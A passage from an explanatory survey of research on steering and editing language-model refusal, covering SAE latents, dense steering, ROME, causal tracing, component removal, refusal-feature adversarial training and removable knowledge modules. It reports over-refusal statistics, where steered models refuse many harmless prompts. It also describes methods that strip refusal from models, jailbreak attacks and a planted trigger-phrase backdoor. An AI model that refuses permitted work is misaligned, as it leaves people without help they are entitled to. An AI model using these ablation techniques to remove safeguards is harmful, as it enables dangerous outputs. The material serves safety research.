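where the denominator is the largest change that was possible. Suppose an edit raises the probability of an answer to the harmless "kill" question from 0.2 to 0.9. Its rewrite score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.88. If it also raises the probability of an answer to a request about killing a person from 0.1 to 0.4, the neighbourhood score for that request is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. An average over unrelated prompts could hide this damage, so the test needs prompts that resemble the target. Santurkar and colleagues took the same precaution with image classifiers when they looked for damage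 in photographs that contain snow.

### Holding a refusal latent at a high value

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on one layer and collected the latents that were active while the model refused a single request. They then raised candidates from this set to a high value on 250 other prompts and kept the latent that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

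The table compares the effects of holding this latent at 10 or 12 with those of a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The refusal rates were measured on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, some of which are disguised.

| | Unmodified | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
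| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering clearly affected its target, but it mostly made the model more likely to refuse any prompt, not better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the latent at 10, and 28 with the latent at 12.

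The lower benchmark scores are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the benchmarks. Accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model chose option C far more often than the others. To test whether refusal was the cause, they repeated the experiment with a latent that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Steering this latent could lower accuracy even more. The damage therefore seems to come from holding a latent at a high value, whatever the latent represents. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B similarly lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

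Both experiments used fairly small SAEs, and a larger one might have had a more precise latent. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, so that most users would never encounter the side effects.

### Steering compared with prompting

The system prompt in that experiment preserved accuracy much better than steering did, and a broader comparison also favoured prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways of making Gemma 2 2B and 9B bring a given concept into their replies. They drew 500 concepts for each of several layers from the published labels of SAE latents. A language model rated every steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the ratings:

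$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing a concept into an incoherent reply.

Prompting scored best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did worse than a difference in means at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The supervised methods used up to 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas the SAE method used only a latent with an automatically generated label. If that label was wrong, steering with the latent was unlikely to succeed.

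*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested this explanation by choosing and labelling the latents with supervision. With that change, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model's own. The earlier result may therefore be due more to the labels than to the directions. But an SAE that needs labelled examples loses part of its advantage over a difference in means, which needs only labelled examples. *AxBench* measures the quality of the steered reply, not whether the model has become worse at mathematics or started to refuse harmless requests, so a high score would not show that an intervention is local.

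### Suppressing harm while adding refusal

Raising a refusal latent leaves the features that support a harmful answer active, so *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also suppresses those features. For each harmful prompt, it lets the unsteered model begin its answer and estimates which latents contributed most to that beginning. It then regenerates the reply with those latents set to zero, while raising a fixed set of latents that are more active in refusals than in ordinary or harmful answers.

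The test used the base version of Qwen3.5 4B and harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as advice for a film's crowdfunding campaign. The prompts had been revised until most of them worked on this model, which explains the high starting figure in the table. Collateral effect measures unintended changes to other outputs, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| | Harmful replies | Coherent refusals | Collapsed replies | GPQA | Collateral effect |
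|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Refusal latents only (O'Brien and colleagues' method) | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 40.0% | 6.2% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 35.1% | 26.4% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 40.0% | 0.1% |

A lower rate of harmful replies isn't enough to show that an edit increased refusal. Raising refusal latents alone cut harmful replies by about 25 points, but the model refused no more often than before, and 19% of its replies were degenerate text. When Ding and colleagues used only the suppressing half of REINS, many replies became harmless without being refusals.

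The gate in the last row is a detector that averages the SAE's activations over the prompt. It switches REINS on only if the average is similar enough to the pattern typical of harmful prompts. This removed nearly all the side effects on other prompts, but it didn't make the intervention itself more precise. A harmless request that triggers the gate by mistake still receives the full intervention. Locality here depends on the detector, and detectors of this kind can fail on long prompts or unfamiliar attacks, as Kramár and colleagues found with probes.

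### Comparing SAE latents with a single direction

The usual argument for SAEs is that editing a few well-chosen latents should change a behaviour with less disturbance than steering along a whole direction. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this argument on refusal. They call steering along a single direction "dense" because the direction normally involves nearly every entry of the residual stream.

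Most of the study involved weakening refusal and measuring how often the model then gave a harmful answer. A reply counted only if a safety classifier judged it unsafe and an automatic check found it coherent. Without the coherence check, a badly disrupted model can look compliant. In one extreme setting, only 31% of replies were coherent. A person read 30 of the incoherent replies that the classifier had called unsafe and found that all 30 were degenerate text.

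An intervention can appear to have few side effects just because it is weak, so Luo and colleagues matched the two methods before comparing them. They did this in two ways:

- They chose strengths at which both methods had the same effect on behaviour, then compared the damage.
- They chose strengths at which both methods changed the activations by the same relative amount, then compared the effect on behaviour.

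When SAE edits and dense steering were matched by behaviour in Gemma 2 9B, neither was clearly better on safety. The remaining differences were at most 1.5 percentage points and could be due to chance. Matching them by the size of the change seemed to favour the SAE. Removing refusal-related latents produced 6.6 to 10.4 points more harmful answers than dense steering, with no measurable loss of ability except when the change was largest.

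This second comparison was flawed because the SAE intervention changed only layer 20, while dense steering spread the same total change across every layer. For a total relative change of about 0.20, dense steering had a strength of only 0.075 at each layer. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with dense steering at layer 20 alone. They also tried a restricted version that used only the part of the refusal direction that the selected latents' directions can express. That part had 68% to 84% of the full direction's length, depending on how many latents they selected.

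The table gives the share of coherent harmful answers, so a higher figure means a more effective intervention, not a better model.

| Relative change at layer 20 | SAE latents removed | Dense steering | Dense steering, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

Dense steering now did better than the SAE in every row. Only the difference between 13.5% and 14.2% is small enough to be due to chance. At the largest change, the SAE intervention also left the model 11 to 12 points worse at mathematics than either kind of dense steering did. A second classifier, trained to judge whether a reply carries out the harmful request, ranked the methods in the same order.

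On other models the SAE kept a large advantage, but only over the weaker baseline, dense steering at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B it produced 30 to 38 points more harmful answers for the same change in activations. In Gemma 2 27B it reached 75% harmful answers with a relative change of 0.28, while dense steering reached 43% with a change of 0.60. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the layer-matched test on these models, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold under that test.

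Another reason to doubt the Llama result is that the dense steering baseline may have been weak. It produced at most 5.7% harmful answers at any strength, which Luo and colleagues attribute to how the model represents refusal. Yet Du and colleagues ended nearly all refusals in the same model by ablating one direction, although they counted refusals, not harmful answers, and calculated the direction differently. Luo and colleagues calculated theirs by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, so it depends on the model's unusual failures to refuse. A direction calculated by comparing harmful and harmless requests might have been a stronger baseline.

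Gemma 2 2B scored 44 to 50 points lower on GSM8K with the SAE intervention than with dense steering. The intervention's apparent effect also depended on the classifier. In one setting, the safety classifier labeled 47.7% of replies as coherent and harmful, while the classifier that checked for completed requests labeled only 0.8% that way. Results from very small models may therefore be a poor guide to larger ones.

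In a control experiment on the 9B model, removing 1,600 random latents lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but cut the score on GSM8K, a math test, from 70.0% to 38.3%. Testing only general knowledge would have made the intervention look harmless.

Developers are more likely to want to add refusal than to remove it. When Luo and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 9B, the two methods had very different costs:

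| Relative change | Harmful requests answered, dense | Harmful requests answered, SAE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 67.5% | 39.8% |
| 0.42 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 67.7% | 13.5% |

For the same change in activations, raising the SAE latents suppressed more harmful answers than dense steering did, but it is fairer to compare settings that make the model about equally safe. Dense steering at 0.42 and the SAE at 0.24 both leave about 18% of harmful requests answered, and the model keeps 67.7% on GSM8K with dense steering, against 51.3% with the SAE. The larger change does less damage, so the size of an edit is a poor substitute for measuring its side effects. The comparison doesn't include refusals of harmless requests, which rose along with refusals of harmful ones when Joad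 and colleagues added refusal directions.

Luo and colleagues conclude that SAEs are more precise for removing a behaviour and that dense steering is better for adding one. Their results support the claim about adding, but the claim about removing conflicts with their layer-matched test, the only one in which both methods acted in the same place. With either method, controlling a behaviour through some latents doesn't block every other route to it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) examines how suppressed behaviour can recover.

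### From rules in images to facts in text

After a weight edit, the model runs without any added components. Researchers used a rank-one edit to replace domes with trees in generated images of churches, and later to correct image classifiers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) adapted the method to language models as ROME (rank-one model editing).

In ROME, the memory is the second matrix of an MLP, $W$. The key is the list of activations of the MLP's neurons, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Suppose someone wants a model to complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy". ROME records the key $k_*$ at the last token of "Paris". It then searches, by small gradual adjustments, for a value $v_*$ that would make the model write "Italy", and changes the matrix so that the key returns this value:

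$$W' = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

As in the image work, $C$ measures how the layer's usual keys vary together.

A small example shows how an edit can cause side effects. Suppose the key $k_*=(1,0)$ currently returns the value (2, 1), the new value is (0, 3), and, for simplicity, $C$ is the identity matrix. The edit then adds (−2, 2) to the output for $k_*$. The output for the key (0, 1) stays the same because that key is orthogonal to $k_*$. The key (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.6 with $k_*$, so its output shifts by (−1.2, 1.2). For refusal, the keys most similar to that of an over-refused question may well belong to dangerous requests with the same vocabulary.

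ROME was built to study how models store knowledge, and it edits only one fact at a time, in one direction. After an edit to a fact about the Space Needle, the model may still give the old answer when asked about Seattle's landmarks. An edited model also generates plausible but false facts related to the new one.

The method doesn't depend on attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model without attention layers. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses it and other methods to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, which is closer to a safety edit than changing a fact is. That experiment used the editing software's default layer without first locating where the model stores the judgement.

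### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

Skipping that step may cost little. ROME's default layer originally came from causal tracing, which looks for the place where a model holds a fact. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer knows the answer. In one example about the Space Needle, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the undisturbed run back into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

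$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring certain layers brings the probability back to 0.47, the effect is about 0.51, so those layers seem to carry much of what the model needs.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. The edits worked even though many facts appeared to be stored well outside the layers that people usually edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%.

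ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. This is one reason these percentages don't prove that tracing finds nothing real. Still, an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little of the fact, and Hase and colleagues found the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

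They also looked for a version of the task in which tracing would help. In the best candidate, they added noise to the subject and edited the weights so that the model would give the right answer despite the noise, which closely matches what tracing measures. The tracing effect predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

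One likely reason is that an edit only has to add a signal that later layers will act on, and edits at many layers can do that without erasing the old fact. Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways would have the same effect. If refusal works similarly, finding the layer where a model computes it would not tell a developer which layer to edit, and the developer would have to try several and compare the side effects. Facts with one-word answers are much simpler than refusals, though, so this is a guess.

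### Closing the components behind a behaviour

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Latents to Wires*, reply that an edit should target the components that produce a behaviour while the model writes, not the place where tracing suggests a fact is stored. The user describes an unwanted behaviour in words. The method then estimates which attention heads and MLP neurons push the model towards it, sets their outputs to zero, and checks whether the behaviour returns through other components. Finally, it restores any components it didn't need to remove.

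They first tested this on a behaviour whose location they knew. They trained eight neurons in layer 30 of Qwen3.5 4B so that a secret phrase made the model give wrong answers when comparing strings. The method initially removed nine components, all in layer 30, including two of the trained neurons. After restoration, removing a single trained neuron was enough.

This is good evidence that the method can find a compact mechanism. It answers Hase and colleagues less completely, because the method tests the effect of removing each candidate before removing it permanently, so its success depends on trial and error as well as localisation. Equally large cuts to other components would be a useful comparison.

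When Jin and colleagues spread the same behaviour over eight neurons in each of three layers, the method had to remove 315 components and could restore only 167. The score on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 79.5% to 54.3%, and restoration raised it to 64.5%. Results for other targets were in between. For example, removing Qwen's statements about its own identity took 38 components and lowered the IFEval score by 3 points.

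They also removed a narrow category of refusal, for requests to write fiction with adult content, from two models. The final edits removed 25 to 56 components, and the models then passed all ten of the easy general tests that had guided restoration. On IFEval, however, Qwen scored 23 points below its original score, and the other model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 17 points below with reasoning off and 5 points below with it on. Directional ablation left a few refusals in the two configurations without reasoning, but kept benchmark scores at their original level in all three configurations. For this target, changing one direction was more local than removing several dozen components.

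Jin and colleagues suggest that developers of open models could protect safety behaviour by training it to be spread out and mixed with general ability. That would make refusal harder to remove, but it would also make over-refusal harder for the developers to correct with a small edit.

### Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction

A developer can use the refusal direction during training without leaving an edit in the finished model. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* to make models harder to attack. They found that four kinds of jailbreak moved a model's activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the normal value along it stopped most of the attacks.

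This seems to conflict with Chua and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction stayed active when another model rephrased the requests. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track harmfulness. Chua and colleagues did find that rephrased requests suppressed the harmfulness direction.

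Yu and colleagues' training method fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while they remove the refusal direction from its activations part of the time. If $x$ is a harmful request, $u$ a harmless one and $p$ the share of cases with the direction removed, the loss is

$$L = -\,p\,\log P(\text{refusal}\mid x,\text{ direction removed})-(1-p)\log P(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\log P(\text{answer}\mid u)$$

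The first term rewards the model for finding another basis for refusing. The last term keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, it is recalculated every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

The table compares each model before and after training. The first three columns after the model's name give the share of attacks that produced a harmful reply.

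| Model | Adversarial suffix | Rephrasing by another model | Direction ablated | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% to 13.3% | 29.9% to 11.5% | 53.3% to 10.4% | 65.9% to 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% to 16.6% | 69.7% to 21.8% | 85.6% to 21.1% | 58.9% to 58.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% to 11.6% | 38.4% to 8.8% | 92.8% to 18.8% | 52.0% to 52.4% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same examples helped much less against ablation, which still worked 44% to 70% of the time. Other kinds of adversarial training matched or beat the new method on some attacks, but none protected nearly as well against ablation, and all needed more compute. The new method needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary training, while one of the others needs over 2,500 times as many because it searches for attacks during training.

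Over-refusal hardly changed, except in Mistral, which answered 88.4% of the harmless *XSTest* prompts, down from 92.4%. Ordinary refusal training caused the same drop in Mistral. However, the training data included other *XSTest* prompts, so this test of over-refusal is fairly easy. The trained Llama still failed when an attack made it reply in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless instructions they used to calculate the direction were too uniform.

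Although the fine-tuning changed matrices throughout the model, it had fewer measured side effects than holding one latent at a high value. But the finished model depends less on that direction, which makes the direction less useful for adjusting refusal later.

### Knowledge in removable modules

Refusal leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so a successful jailbreak can extract it. A developer could leave the dangerous texts out of training, but would then need a separate model for each group of users that needs different access. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which store chosen kinds of knowledge in parts of the model that a developer can switch off. The developer decides where the knowledge should go before training, instead of searching a finished model for a feature.

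GRAM adds several small MLPs, the modules, beside the main MLP in each layer. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i\ge2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment there were four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. With four switches, one model has 16 possible configurations.

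The training text carries labels that determine which weights learn from it. On general text, the main network learns as usual, and sometimes a random module is switched on so that the network adapts to having one present. On virology text, the main network and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and the module always learns from the result. In the main experiment, the main network also learned from half of the specialised batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes its weights as frozen during this step. Letting the main network learn more from these batches improves the model's command of the subject, but more of that knowledge then remains when the module is off.

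Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicts text on that subject. Their compute ratio compares the model with an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects that are switched on and 0 for subjects that are switched off. In practice it doesn't reach 0, because even with virology switched off, general knowledge of language helps the model predict a virology paper.

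In a test with children's stories sorted by topic, the ratio was 0.95 for topics switched on and 0.61 for one switched off. Models that had never seen the removed topic scored 0.65 on it. GRAM also came close to models trained on filtered data in a test with 800 million parameters and real documents. It needed one training run to support five sets of subjects, while filtering needed five.

To test whether the removal lasts, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages about the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering the training data did, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited attack and expect more fine-tuning data to partly restore the knowledge even in models trained on filtered text.

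GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. Its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering treats unlabelled text as general, so it lets the dangerous part through, whereas GRAM switches on every module for such text. Roland and colleagues think that a module that has already begun to specialise in virology then learns most of the content of the unlabelled virology papers, but they haven't tested this directly.

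The GRAM experiments used models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models lost more when a module was turned off. The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model's score jumped on the subject it kept, which the researchers attribute to unsuitable settings. LoRA adapters, trained separately for each subject on top of a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in most tests, but unlike the GRAM modules, they interfered with one another when several were active.

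All of these models are small by current standards, and how well a model predicts text is only an indirect measure of what someone could do with it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap so much with ordinary science that no module can hold it separately.

GRAM separates subjects but doesn't separate harmful from harmless uses of them. Switching off virology takes away help for vaccine researchers as well as attackers, so the edit is local to virology but not to its harmful uses. It could also weaken harm recognition within that field, because a model that knows little virology may not notice that a technical request is dangerous. Roland and colleagues worked only with pretrained models and don't know whether the separation would survive post-training, where models learn most of their refusals.
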